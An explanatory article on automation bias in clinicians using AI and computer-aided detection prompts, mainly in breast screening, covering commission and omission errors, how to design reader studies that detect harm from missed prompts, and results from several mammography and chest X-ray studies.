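# Automation bias in clinicians: how false and missing AI prompts change their decisions, and how to test for it

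## What AI prompts are and how they can mislead a clinician

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves, and to discount other evidence or fail to seek it. In medicine, the output comes from software that analyses an image, a heart tracing or a patient's record and alerts a clinician to a possible problem. This software can find disease that clinicians overlook, but it also makes mistakes, and clinicians who use it sometimes make errors they would have avoided alone. They may act on a warning about a healthy patient, or miss disease in a sick one because no warning appeared. Most of the research comes from breast screening, in which clinicians examine mammograms (breast X-rays) from women without symptoms to look for early cancers.

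A prompt is any mark, score, label or alert that signals to a clinician that something may be wrong. Here the word does not mean the text that people type into a language model. In imaging, the oldest form is a mark, such as a circle or triangle, on the suspicious spot. A tool can also give a suspicion score to that spot or to the whole examination, or label the whole case, for example as "suspicious", without showing where the problem is. Outside imaging, prompts are often alerts that interrupt other work, such as a message on a prescribing screen that two drugs interact. Others are written suggestions, such as the diagnosis that an electrocardiogram (ECG) machine prints above the tracing or a paragraph of advice from a language model. The United States Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives as current examples a tool that flags lung cancer on a radiograph, one that warns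 of sepsis, and one that drafts messages to patients. In each case, the clinician goes from making a judgement to reviewing one.

The form of a prompt determines what a clinician can check. Unlike a label on the whole case, a mark shows the clinician where to look. Tools that place marks usually compute a score first and show a mark only above some threshold, so low-scoring spots stay blank. If a tool displays the score itself, the clinician sees a number even when it is low, and a low score for a woman with cancer reassures the clinician more explicitly than a missing mark would.

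### From the image to the recall decision

The clinician who interprets a screening mammogram, called the reader, has to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describe the typical procedure with older tools, known as computer-aided detection or CAD. The reader first interprets the mammogram as usual, then switches on the tool and looks at a digitized copy with marks on it. The reader goes back to the marked places to check for anything missed and revises the first opinion if necessary. The tool only marks places to check, and the reader must decide whether a marked spot is a cancer or a harmless patch of dense tissue.

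The procedure is meant to let marks add recalls, but never to let the absence of a mark remove one. The 1998 labelling of a leading CAD device warned users not to drop a finding because the device had failed to mark it, but readers may not be able to follow that warning.

Now suppose the woman has a small cancer in her left breast. If the tool marks the cancer, it has given a true prompt, even if it also marks two harmless spots. If it places no marks on her images, hers is an unmarked cancer. If it marks only the wrong places, hers is an incorrectly marked cancer. Both count as missing prompts (false-negative outputs), but in the second case the marks also draw the reader's attention to harmless spots, and the reader may recall the woman because of one of them. A study that counts only recall decisions would score that recall as a success. Alberdi and colleagues examined 5,839 reports by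 50 readers on 59 cancer cases and found that about 13.5% of recalls were based on a feature that was not the cancer, whether or not the reader had used the tool.

If the woman is healthy, any mark at all is a false-positive prompt, and only a blank image is correct.

When the tool misleads a reader, the reader's own mistake is called a commission error or an omission error. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, such as recalling a healthy woman because the tool marked a harmless spot. An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no prompt, such as letting a cancer go because the tool didn't mark it. Readers also recall healthy women and miss cancers without any software, so a wrong decision after a wrong or missing prompt is evidence of automation bias only if readers make it more often with the tool than without it.

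### Why most prompts in screening are false

Sensitivity and specificity describe the accuracy of both tools and clinicians. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases correctly called positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly called negative. These two numbers are not enough to calculate how often a prompt is true, because that also depends on how common the disease is.

Suppose 60 out of 10,000 women have cancer, and a tool marks 90% of the cancers and 40% of the normal cases. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 60%.

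| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 54 | 3,976 | 4,030 |
| Not marked | 6 | 5,964 | 5,970 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Only about one marked woman in 75 has cancer. The reader who dismisses a mark will be right nearly every time, and must still not dismiss the 54 that matter. Among the women without a mark, about one in 1,000 has cancer, against one in 167 among all the women screened. (The table puts all six missed cancers in the unmarked row. If stray marks fall on them as often as on healthy breasts, two or three of the six will in fact carry a mark in the wrong place.)

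The same tool looks far better in a laboratory. The test set that Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed held 60 cancers and 120 normal cases, a much higher proportion of cancers than any screening clinic sees. On that set, the tool in the table would mark 54 of the cancers and 48 of the normal cases, so more than half of the marked women would have cancer.

Real CAD tools of that period produced many prompts. The market leader, the R2 ImageChecker M1000, had a published sensitivity of up to 90% and, in one study, averaged 2.06 prompts per case. At that rate, screening 10,000 women would produce more than 20,000 prompts.

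Deep-learning tools have since replaced these older programs. Engineers largely specified by hand what the older software should look for, such as clusters of bright specks or star-shaped masses. A deep-learning tool instead learns its own patterns from large collections of images with known diagnoses, and it often scores the whole examination as well as marking regions. Higher specificity reduces false marks, but when a disease is rare they can still outnumber the true ones. At 90% specificity, the tool in the table would still mark 994 healthy women alongside its 54 cancers, and specificity would have to reach about 99.5% for the numbers of true and false marked cases to be equal. A more accurate tool also does not necessarily make its user more careful. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring that trait, cites research in which people were more likely to monitor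 a system poorly when it was highly reliable. Results from the older tools therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the newer ones, whose effects on clinicians could be better or worse.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias came from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights. They applied the term to the omission and commission errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an episode from these trials in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire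 afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

The pilot trials had no comparison group working without the aid, so they could not show that the aid caused the missed events. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Linda Skitka describes an experiment that included such a group. Eighty students flew a simple simulator in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button at points along a route and watched four gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid gave no message for six that needed a response and a wrong instruction for six others.

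Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake. The omission figure is stronger evidence of the aid's effect because both groups met the same events. Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, so Skitka treats the commission figure as a description of how common the error is.

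The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Alberdi and colleagues define automation bias as making more errors with a computer's help than without it on the same task. By that definition, whether the students showed automation bias depends on which events are counted, because the aid improved their average but made them do worse on the events where it failed. The students also underestimated how often the aid announced events, guessing about 81% when the true figure was 94%.

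A second experiment in the same report, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error, though the second student also had multiplication problems to solve. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction nor telling students that they must verify had any effect. The only remedy that helped was explaining the two kinds of error and how to prevent them. Students given this explanation made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but made no fewer omission errors.

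Results from students watching gauges may only partly apply to radiologists. Alberdi and colleagues argue that the tasks have much in common, since in both a person searches a complex display for a target, and both misses and false alarms have consequences. They later tested readers on cancers that a CAD tool had missed. But they point out an important difference, which is that the students could check the aid against instruments that were always right, whereas a mammogram reader has only the images and the marks. A student who missed an unannounced event had failed to check a gauge, but a reader who misses an unmarked cancer may have looked carefully, seen something ambiguous, and dismissed it because it had no mark.

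Other parts of medicine use the same terms. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* counts failing to notice a prescribing mistake as an omission error and accepting a false alert as a commission error. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, predicts, but does not show, that such models will also cause commission errors, for example by leading a doctor to start HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal (fungal) infection.

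### Compliance and reliance

A clinician can respond well when a tool prompts them and badly when it doesn't, or the reverse. Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting when the alarm is silent. In screening, a reader who recalls a woman because of a mark is complying, and a reader who dismisses an ambiguous shadow because it has no mark is relying. Too much compliance produces commission errors when the prompt is false, and too much reliance produces omission errors when the prompt is missing.

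Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), suggested that compliance and reliance might be separate dimensions of trust. Later work has been more cautious about the word "trust". *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* treats compliance and reliance purely as observable behaviour, which leaves their cause open. A radiologist who recalls a woman whose scan the tool marked may trust the tool, or may fear having to explain later a decision to ignore it.

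Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, offers a way to measure compliance and reliance. In this theory, each reader has a cutoff, which is how suspicious an image must look before the reader recalls the woman. A reader who uses the tool lowers the cutoff when a mark appears and raises it when none does, while a reader who ignores the tool keeps the same cutoff. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes how to measure both behaviors by comparing the cutoff in each situation with a neutral cutoff and with the best possible one.

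The best cutoff depends on the tool. With the tool in the table, a mark multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.25 (90% divided by 40%), and the absence of a mark divides them by six (60% divided by 10%). If the tool's mistakes were independent of the reader's, an ideal reader would move the cutoff one way for a marked image and further the other way for an unmarked one. Automation bias means moving it too far, and automation neglect, giving a correct output less weight than it deserves, means not moving it far enough. On these figures, some reliance on the absence of a mark is reasonable, but this calculation is too simple for real mammograms because the mistakes can overlap. Alberdi and colleagues found that their CAD tool tended to miss the same cancers that unaided readers missed.

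### Complacency and alert fatigue

Automation bias overlaps with complacency, and some authors use the terms almost interchangeably. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives three conditions for complacency: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. Complacency means checking too little, whereas automation bias also covers people who check properly but give the tool's output too much weight. For example, a reader who skims an unmarked mammogram and misses the tumour is complacent, while one who sees the tumour but decides that the tool would have marked a real cancer is biased without being complacent. Neither reader recalls the woman, so recall records cannot be used to tell the two errors apart. Alberdi and colleagues also object to the term "complacency" because it blames the user when the problem often lies in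 the design of the tool.

Alert fatigue has the opposite effect: after enough false alarms, a clinician stops responding even to true ones, which in Meyer's terms is a loss of compliance. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, a study of road hazards, cites simulator experiments in which drivers complied less with collision warnings that often sounded without cause. Other simulator studies found similar compliance across different false-alarm rates. One found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

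Alberdi and colleagues suggest that, unlike those drivers, mammogram readers who see many false marks may become more likely to be misled by missing ones. When most marks are false, a blank image becomes more informative than a marked one, and readers may come to rely on it. The same reader could then dismiss a true mark on one mammogram and miss a cancer on the next because the tool had left it unmarked.

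## Designing a reader study that can detect the harm

The reader study is the standard experiment for testing a tool on clinicians. Researchers assemble a fixed set of cases whose true status they know, ask clinicians to judge them with and without the tool, and compare the results. They often report only averages, such as the readers' average sensitivity with and without prompts. These averages can match even when the tool changed clinicians' decisions on individual cases.

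A tool can harm patients without changing readers' average sensitivity. Suppose its prompts lead readers to recall 20 women with cancer whom they would otherwise have sent home, but missing prompts lead them to send home 20 other women with cancer whom they would have recalled. Average sensitivity stays the same, but the tool has delayed 20 diagnoses. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of current tools for three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement in any outcome when junior or senior radiologists used the software. This result would occur if readers ignored the software or if it helped and harmed their decisions equally.

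### How gains and losses combine

Researchers can detect the harm by dividing the cancers into those the tool marks correctly and those it misses, then measuring readers on each group with and without prompts. They can use the same groups for sessions without the tool, because they know which cancers it would have marked.

Let *s* be the tool's sensitivity. A reader's overall sensitivity is then a weighted average: *s* times the reader's sensitivity on the marked cancers, plus (1 − *s*) times the reader's sensitivity on the missed ones. This holds both with and without prompts. Subtracting the average without prompts from the average with them gives

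net change in sensitivity = *s* × gain on marked cancers − (1 − *s*) × loss on missed cancers.

If prompts raise readers' sensitivity by 3 percentage points on cancers the tool marks and lower it by 25 points on cancers it misses, a tool that marks 90% of cancers raises overall sensitivity by (0.9 × 3) − (0.1 × 25) = 0.2 points. Out of 1,000 cancers, readers would find 27 more of the 900 marked and 25 fewer of the 100 unmarked. No reader study of ordinary size could distinguish a 0.2-point change from zero.

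If the tool misses a third of the cancers in the test set, the gain shrinks to 2.0 points, the loss grows to 8.3, and the net change is about −6.3 points, even though the readers respond to each kind of cancer exactly as before. Only the mix of cases has changed. At a tool sensitivity of 25/28, or about 89%, the gain and loss would cancel out and the study would find no average effect.

For healthy women, the net change in readers' specificity is likewise the tool's specificity times the gain on unmarked normal cases, minus the tool's false-positive rate times the loss on marked ones.

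In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues recommend this kind of weighted sum to predict a tool's effect in a clinic from its effect in a study. The idea goes back to *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, which treats the reader and the tool as one system and examines how often both fail on the same case. The prediction can only be preliminary, because the gain and the loss are not fixed properties of a tool. Readers may respond differently to an image without prompts when cancers are rare, or when they have often seen the tool fail.

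### The Taylor trial and what its average concealed

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) ran a large British trial of the R2 ImageChecker, reported in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians each judged 180 cases, once with a sheet showing the tool's marks and once without. The cases included 60 cancers, 40 of which screening had detected. The other 20 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Experts judged in retrospect that the original readers should have recalled these 20 women. The trial found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity with or without the marks.

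Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, obtained the trial's data and divided the decisions by whether the tool had been right:

| Cases | Wrong decisions without prompts | Wrong decisions with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the tool marked correctly | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Cancers the tool missed | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Normal cases with no marks | 15.5% | 9.7% |
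| Normal cases with marks | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| All cancers | 24.7% | 24.2% |
| All normal cases | 18.3% | 18.2% |

An ordinary analysis reports only the last two rows. In the four rows above them, readers made fewer errors with prompts when the tool was right and more when it was wrong. The tool marked 45 of the 60 cancers correctly, so the formula gives 0.75 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 2.3, a net gain of about half a point.

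These differences are small, and only the one for unmarked normal cases was statistically significant by itself. The evidence that the effect of prompts differed between groups is somewhat stronger. Among the cancers the tool missed, 89 decisions changed from right to wrong when readers had prompts, and 73 changed from wrong to right. Among those it marked correctly, 113 changed from right to wrong and 147 from wrong to right. An exact test comparing these two groups of cancers gave p = 0.027, but it treated the decisions as independent even though they came from the same 50 readers and 60 cancers. A second test, which used each cancer as the unit of analysis, gave p = 0.045.

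The table also shows why two shortcuts are misleading. One is to test readers only with the tool and compare their errors on cases it got right with their errors on cases it got wrong. Here that would mean comparing 12.4% with 59.4% and blaming the tool for the 47-point difference. Nearly all of that difference was there without prompts, because the cancers the tool missed were also hard for readers to detect. The harm from missing prompts is the increase from 57.1% without the tool to 59.4% with it.

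The other shortcut is to calculate the benefit without watching anyone use the tool. Readers working alone missed a cancer 741 times out of 2,994, and the tool had marked the cancer in 314 of those misses. If they had recalled those 314 as well as every cancer they caught alone, their sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points, but it actually rose by about half a point. Alberdi and colleagues note that an earlier evaluation used similar reasoning to estimate a potential gain of 16 points.

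### Whether skilled readers lose more

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, used the same data to examine which readers did better with prompts and which did worse. They call a decision aided if the reader recalled a cancer with prompts but not without them, and hindered if the reader recalled it only without them. Decisions that were right both times cancel out, so the change in sensitivity equals the share of aided decisions minus the share of hindered ones.

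In the counts above, 220 decisions about cancers were aided and 202 hindered, out of 2,988 pairs. The average is near zero even though 422 decisions (14%) changed. The tool did not cause all of these changes, since readers are inconsistent and would change some decisions on any second reading. To find out how many would change anyway, researchers would have to ask some readers to judge the cases twice without the tool.

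Povyakalo and colleagues then estimated how the effect varied with the difficulty of the cancer and the skill of the reader. They measured difficulty as the share of readers who missed the cancer without prompts. They measured skill, which they call discriminating ability, as unaided sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. For the 44 less discriminating readers, prompts raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028). For the six most discriminating readers, prompts lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257).

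If this is right, a tool meant to prevent missed cancers does the most harm to the best readers' decisions, on the cancers where their skill matters most. But the analysis was exploratory. Povyakalo and colleagues didn't fix the dividing lines in advance. They plotted the estimated effect, drew the lines where gain turned into loss, and compared the resulting groups in the same data. The confidence intervals aren't adjusted for that search, so they are too narrow. The larger figure, a fall of 14.5 points, also comes from few decisions. Six readers and 15 cancers make 90 pairs, so the fall is about 13 recalls. The result also doesn't show that missing prompts caused the harm. When the researchers looked separately at cancers the tool marked correctly and cancers it missed, they found no significant effect on the six readers in either group.

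Sorting readers by their unaided scores also introduces regression to the mean. A reader who scores very well in one session has usually had some luck, and will tend to do worse in the next whatever the tool does. Povyakalo and colleagues reply that readers' discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity (p = 0.08). This is weak reassurance, because sensitivity is one of the two components of the ability score. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), a study of individual lesions from the same trial, handled the problem better by calculating reader skill and lesion difficulty from both sessions together. It again found a loss among the best 10–20% of readers, on lesions of moderate difficulty. The tool had marked these lesions correctly, so missing prompts cannot explain the loss. The researchers suggest that prompts may mainly distract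 such readers.

A much larger study of chest X-rays shows how easily a link between skill and benefit can arise by accident. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed the judgements of 140 radiologists on 324 patients. The radiologists gave each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart, a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured error as the distance from a reference value. With AI assistance, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit.

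Yu and colleagues found no significant link between radiologists' unaided error and the benefit of assistance when they measured the two on separate sets of cases, a method they call split sampling. When they used the same cases for both, each extra point of error had seemed to add about 0.36 points of benefit. That false link resembles Povyakalo's result, in which weak readers gained and strong ones lost. Yu's finding doesn't refute that result, which concerned hard cancers in particular and a tool that displayed marks instead of probabilities. But nobody should decide which radiologists get a tool based on Povyakalo's six readers until a new study has tested the claim with split samples and cutoffs fixed beforehand.

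The tool's own accuracy was a better guide to whether assistance would help or harm. Where the tool's probability was within 20 points of the reference, assistance reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. Where it was more than 80 points out, assistance increased their error by 16.8 points, though only 371 data points fell into that group, compared with 176,130 in the first. The pattern held for eight of the 15 findings and reversed for two, and there was no clear trend in how well radiologists ranked diseased above healthy patients. Even so, it supports splitting results by the tool's correctness in the main analysis of a reader study, and by readers' skill in a secondary one.

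### Readers, order and the gap between sessions

Taylor and colleagues had every reader judge every case both with and without prompts. This keeps differences in skill between readers from distorting the comparison, and it lets researchers compare decisions about the same cancer. But readers may remember cases. Using different readers for each condition avoids that problem, but if the readers with the tool are less skilled, the tool can look harmful when it isn't. This could have affected the follow-up experiment by Alberdi's group on missed cancers, which compared 20 readers who had prompts with 19 others who did not.

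Yu and colleagues used both kinds of design. In one, 107 radiologists each judged 30 patients with assistance and 30 others without it. Each radiologist still served as their own comparison, and could not be influenced by remembering a patient from an earlier reading. But the aided and unaided readings of any one patient came from different people, so this design needs many readers. In the other, 33 radiologists judged the same 60 patients under four conditions, with and without the AI and with and without the clinical history. For a rare group such as missed cancers, repeating the cases is usually better, because every reader then judges every case both with and without the AI.

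A cheaper design records the reader's opinion before and after the marks appear, in a single session. This matches the prescribed way of using CAD, but the first opinion is not a true unaided reading. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader who knows that marks are coming may leave a doubtful shadow unreported at first and wait to see whether the tool marks it. If the shadow is a cancer and the tool doesn't mark it, the reader misses it without ever changing an opinion, and the study records no harm. Only a session without the tool can reveal this loss. Recording both opinions in the session with the tool still helps to separate findings that readers dropped after seeing an image without marks from findings they never reported.

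The order of the sessions matters because people improve with practice and remember what they have seen. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a study of AI assistance in reading scans, every radiologist worked unassisted first and assisted second. The share of cases in which one of their three suggested diagnoses was correct rose from 75.4% to 78.3%, which was not significant. Even if the rise had been significant, nobody could have told how much of it was due to practice. A fixed order like this can also hide harm, because the benefit of a second look offsets the damage done by the tool. Taylor and colleagues avoided these problems by randomising the order separately for each reader.

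Randomising does not stop readers from remembering cases, though. A reader who first saw a small cancer with a mark on it may find it again without the mark, and one who dismissed an unmarked cancer may dismiss it again when it is marked. These effects make the two sessions more alike, so the study underestimates both the gain and the loss from the prompts. The usual remedy is a washout, a gap long enough for readers to forget the cases. In *The virtual reference radiologist* the gap averaged 6.3 days and was sometimes less than a day, which is a short time to forget striking images. A longer gap delays the study and risks losing readers. Shuffling the cases between sessions helps a little, and comparing only the first sessions gives a rough check, since no reader has seen the cases before.

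### Choosing the cases

Unselected screening cases would be impractical for studying missing prompts because so few contain a cancer that the tool fails to mark. With six cancers per 1,000 women and a tool that marks 90% of them, researchers would need 25,000 women to get 15 unmarked cancers. The readers in the Taylor trial normally read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so reading that many could take one of them five years. Researchers therefore use an enriched test set, which has a higher proportion of disease, tool errors, or both than a clinic would see.

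The overall average from an enriched case set is almost useless for predicting a tool's effect in a clinic. Taylor and colleagues designed their second study, with 35 readers and 120 cases, to favour the tool. All 44 cancers were ones that a film reader had previously missed, and the researchers preferentially included those the tool had marked. Sensitivity rose from 0.78 to 0.81, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 6.4. Including many cancers that the tool had missed would push the average the other way. To estimate the effect in a clinic, researchers can, with caution, take the gain on marked cancers and the loss on missed ones, and weight them by the tool's sensitivity there. Anyone assessing a reader study should therefore ask for the two figures separately, and ask how the researchers selected the cases.

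This caution is needed because enrichment can change how readers behave as well as the average result. Alberdi and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists behave differently when disease is more common in the set. Someone who has just found five cancers in 20 cases may look harder at the next unmarked image than someone who has seen 300 normal cases in a row. If so, the study would underestimate the harm. It could also overestimate the harm, because trial readers lack the earlier mammograms, medical records and second opinion that might help them find a missed cancer in practice. To measure the effect of enrichment, researchers could give similar readers the same cancers missed by the AI in two sets, one with many normal cases and one with few.

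### Real or simulated prompts, and what to tell readers

Using the tool's real output preserves the link between its errors and the difficulty of the cases. In the Taylor trial, the tool marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers and only four of the 15 harder ones. (That makes 41, although Povyakalo and colleagues elsewhere count 45 correctly marked cancers.) But researchers can't tell what would have happened if the tool had marked a particular hard cancer that it missed.

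Researchers can simulate AI output by adding or removing marks on the same image and showing different versions to different readers, so the cancer stays the same and only the prompt changes. In a similar study by Zheng and colleagues, described in the handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues, seven radiologists read mammograms without prompts and then under four combinations of missed cancers and false marks.

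Readers may notice that invented errors are unrealistic. Researchers who watched readers use the R2 tool found that the readers formed beliefs about what it would and would not mark, which Alberdi and colleagues call a "biography" of the tool. Readers often predicted a mark before seeing it. If a simulated tool fails to mark an obvious tumour, such readers will stop trusting the images it leaves unmarked, and the study will find less reliance than a real tool would produce. A sensible compromise is to collect real output from the tool at several thresholds and show the same cancer with its mark at one threshold and without it at another. This works only for cancers whose scores fall between the thresholds, but these are the cancers whose marks a change of threshold would add or remove.

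Researchers should tell readers only what they would know about the tool in a clinic. This includes ordinary training and the tool's published accuracy, but not its error rate in the enriched set. Readers who know that the tool misses a third of these cancers will sensibly ignore the absence of a prompt, and researchers will learn little about readers who have no such warning. The right answers should also be withheld during the sessions, because readers could use them to estimate the error rate.

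Readers in the Taylor trial were trained and knew that the study was about CAD, but had no detailed information about the implications of their choices, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*. Yu and colleagues showed their radiologists sample predictions from the model beforehand so that they could judge how far to trust it. Concealing the tool's true error rate makes the results harder to interpret, however. A reader who believes the published accuracy can reasonably give some weight to the absence of a prompt, so finding fewer of the cancers that the tool missed does not by itself prove that readers relied on it too much. Researchers should tell readers the true error rate afterwards, especially if they will go on using the tool.

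### Scoring lesions as well as cases

The simplest outcome is whether the reader recalled the woman, but this counts recalling a woman with cancer as a success even if the reader recalled her for something other than the cancer. The Taylor trial had 196 such recalls with prompts and 196 without, but individual decisions varied more than these equal totals suggest, as only 78 of the recalls involved the same reader and the same woman both times.

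To investigate the recall decisions, Alberdi and colleagues went back to the paper forms on which readers had drawn the position of each finding and rated how suspicious it looked from 1 to 5. They concentrated on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. An expert had identified 82 cancerous features in these cancers, and the tool had correctly marked 48 of them. With prompts, readers were 2.0 points more likely to rate a correctly marked feature as suspicious and 3.7 points less likely to do so for the other 34, and both changes were statistically significant. Weighting them as in the formula gives 48/82 × 2.0 − 34/82 × 3.7, or about −0.4 points. This matches the overall change they measured, which did not differ significantly from zero.

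This is better evidence of harm than the recall figures because it shows readers overlooking or downgrading the cancer itself. On the same images of women with cancer, prompts also made readers 4.9 points more likely to rate a falsely marked harmless area as suspicious.

Lesion scoring takes more work and judgement than scoring the recall decision alone. Two readers may draw the same finding in slightly different places, and a different rule for what counts as finding the cancer would change the number of recalls classed as mistaken. Alberdi and colleagues relied on a single expert to locate the cancers. The recall decision still matters most directly to the patient, since a woman recalled for the wrong spot may still receive the right diagnosis. A new study should record both the recall decision and the lesion location, which takes little extra effort if readers mark the position on screen.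 The researchers should write the rule for matching marks to cancers before they see any results.

### How many readers and how many tool errors

The number of tool errors in the case set usually limits what a study can detect. The Taylor trial collected about 750 decisions on missed cancers in each condition, but on only 15 cancers. Alberdi and colleagues judged that the set contained too few missed cancers, especially unmarked ones, to estimate their effect on readers.

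Adding readers does not solve this. If the loss differs from one cancer to another and from one reader to another, the variance of the estimated average loss is roughly

(variance between cancers ÷ number of cancers) + (variance between readers ÷ number of readers) + (remaining variance ÷ number of cancers × readers).

Adding readers shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. Suppose the true loss varies between missed cancers with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 15 cancers, the standard error cannot fall below 15/√15, or 3.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends at least 7.6 points either way, even with unlimited readers. Narrowing it to 3 points either way would take about 96 missed cancers. To distinguish unmarked from incorrectly marked cancers, the study needs enough cases of each.

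Too few readers cause the same problem in the second term. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a study of lung cancer imaging, used two radiologists. The one with 26 years' experience improved significantly with assistance, while the other, who had 15 years' experience and a better unaided score, did not. The paper suggests a ceiling effect, in which a good reader has little room to improve. Two readers are too few to distinguish that explanation from chance, regression to the mean or any other difference between them. A few dozen readers may be enough to estimate an average loss. Identifying which readers lose most takes far more, and even with 140 radiologists, Yu and colleagues found no trait that reliably predicted it.

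## Testing what happens when the tool marks nothing

The Taylor trial of a CAD tool had too few missing prompts to show how they affect readers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues followed it up in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), using a test set in which the tool had missed most of the cancers. In 2026, a group at the University of Nottingham published a similar test of a deep-learning tool, in which they also tracked readers' eye movements. In both experiments, readers found far fewer of the cancers the tool had missed when they read with the tool than without it, but something besides the tool could explain part of the difference in each.

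### Cancers that an older tool missed

Alberdi and colleagues asked 20 readers from three British screening centres to judge 60 cases with the tool's marks. All 20 had used the tool, the R2 ImageChecker, in the Taylor trial, so they knew that it was very sensitive. Thirty of the 60 women had cancer. The tool had marked the cancer correctly in 10 of these cases, marked only the wrong place in 11, and marked nothing in nine. It had missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about 30% in the trial. (The paper's abstract says half, but its table of cases shows 20 out of 30.) The cases came from a collection that the manufacturer had used to train the software, so the cancers it still missed were probably unusually hard for it.

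The researchers tried to hide the tool's higher miss rate from the readers. They used the same number of cases as in each set of the earlier trial and nearly the same number of correctly marked cancers (10, compared with 11 to 13). The new set contained 30 cancers, which the researchers hoped would not seem strange because the earlier sets had contained up to 25.

Readers using the tool recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, and individual readers' rates ranged from 27% to 70%. Readers using the same tool in the trial had recalled 76%. Either the missing marks had misled the readers or these cancers were very hard to see. Without a comparison group, the researchers couldn't tell which, so they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the tool.

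| Cases | Number | Correct decisions with prompts | Correct decisions without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers, incorrectly marked | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers, unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |
| Normal cases with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases with no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The differences were statistically significant for both incorrectly marked and unmarked cancers, and nearly twice as large for unmarked cancers. None of the 20 readers with the tool recalled either of two women with unmarked cancers. Of the 19 readers without it, six recalled one of these women and four recalled the other.

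A conference abstract by the same group, *Automation bias in medical decision making* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), gives different scores for unmarked cancers, 46% with the tool and 88% without. In the 2004 paper, readers without the tool scored 46% on unmarked cancers and 88% on unmarked normal cases. The abstract probably mixes up two rows of a table, and the correct comparison for unmarked cancers is 21% with the tool and 46% without.

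Some cancers do not show on a mammogram, so missing them is not a reader's error. To identify these, the researchers asked six senior readers from the group without the tool to look at the 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. For five of the cancers, at least two of the six readers said they could see nothing even with a magnifying glass. After reviewing all the ratings, the researchers judged that six cancers were probably invisible, four of them unmarked and two incorrectly marked, and repeated the analysis without them. Of the remaining cancers, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked ones with the tool and 54% without it, and 55% of the incorrectly marked ones with the tool and 67% without it.

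Removing the invisible cancers reduced the gap for unmarked cancers only from 25 points to 21. But the 21-point gap is based on just five cancers, so it may not hold for others.

### How much of the difference came from the tool

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The others were radiographers and breast clinicians. The researchers considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications.

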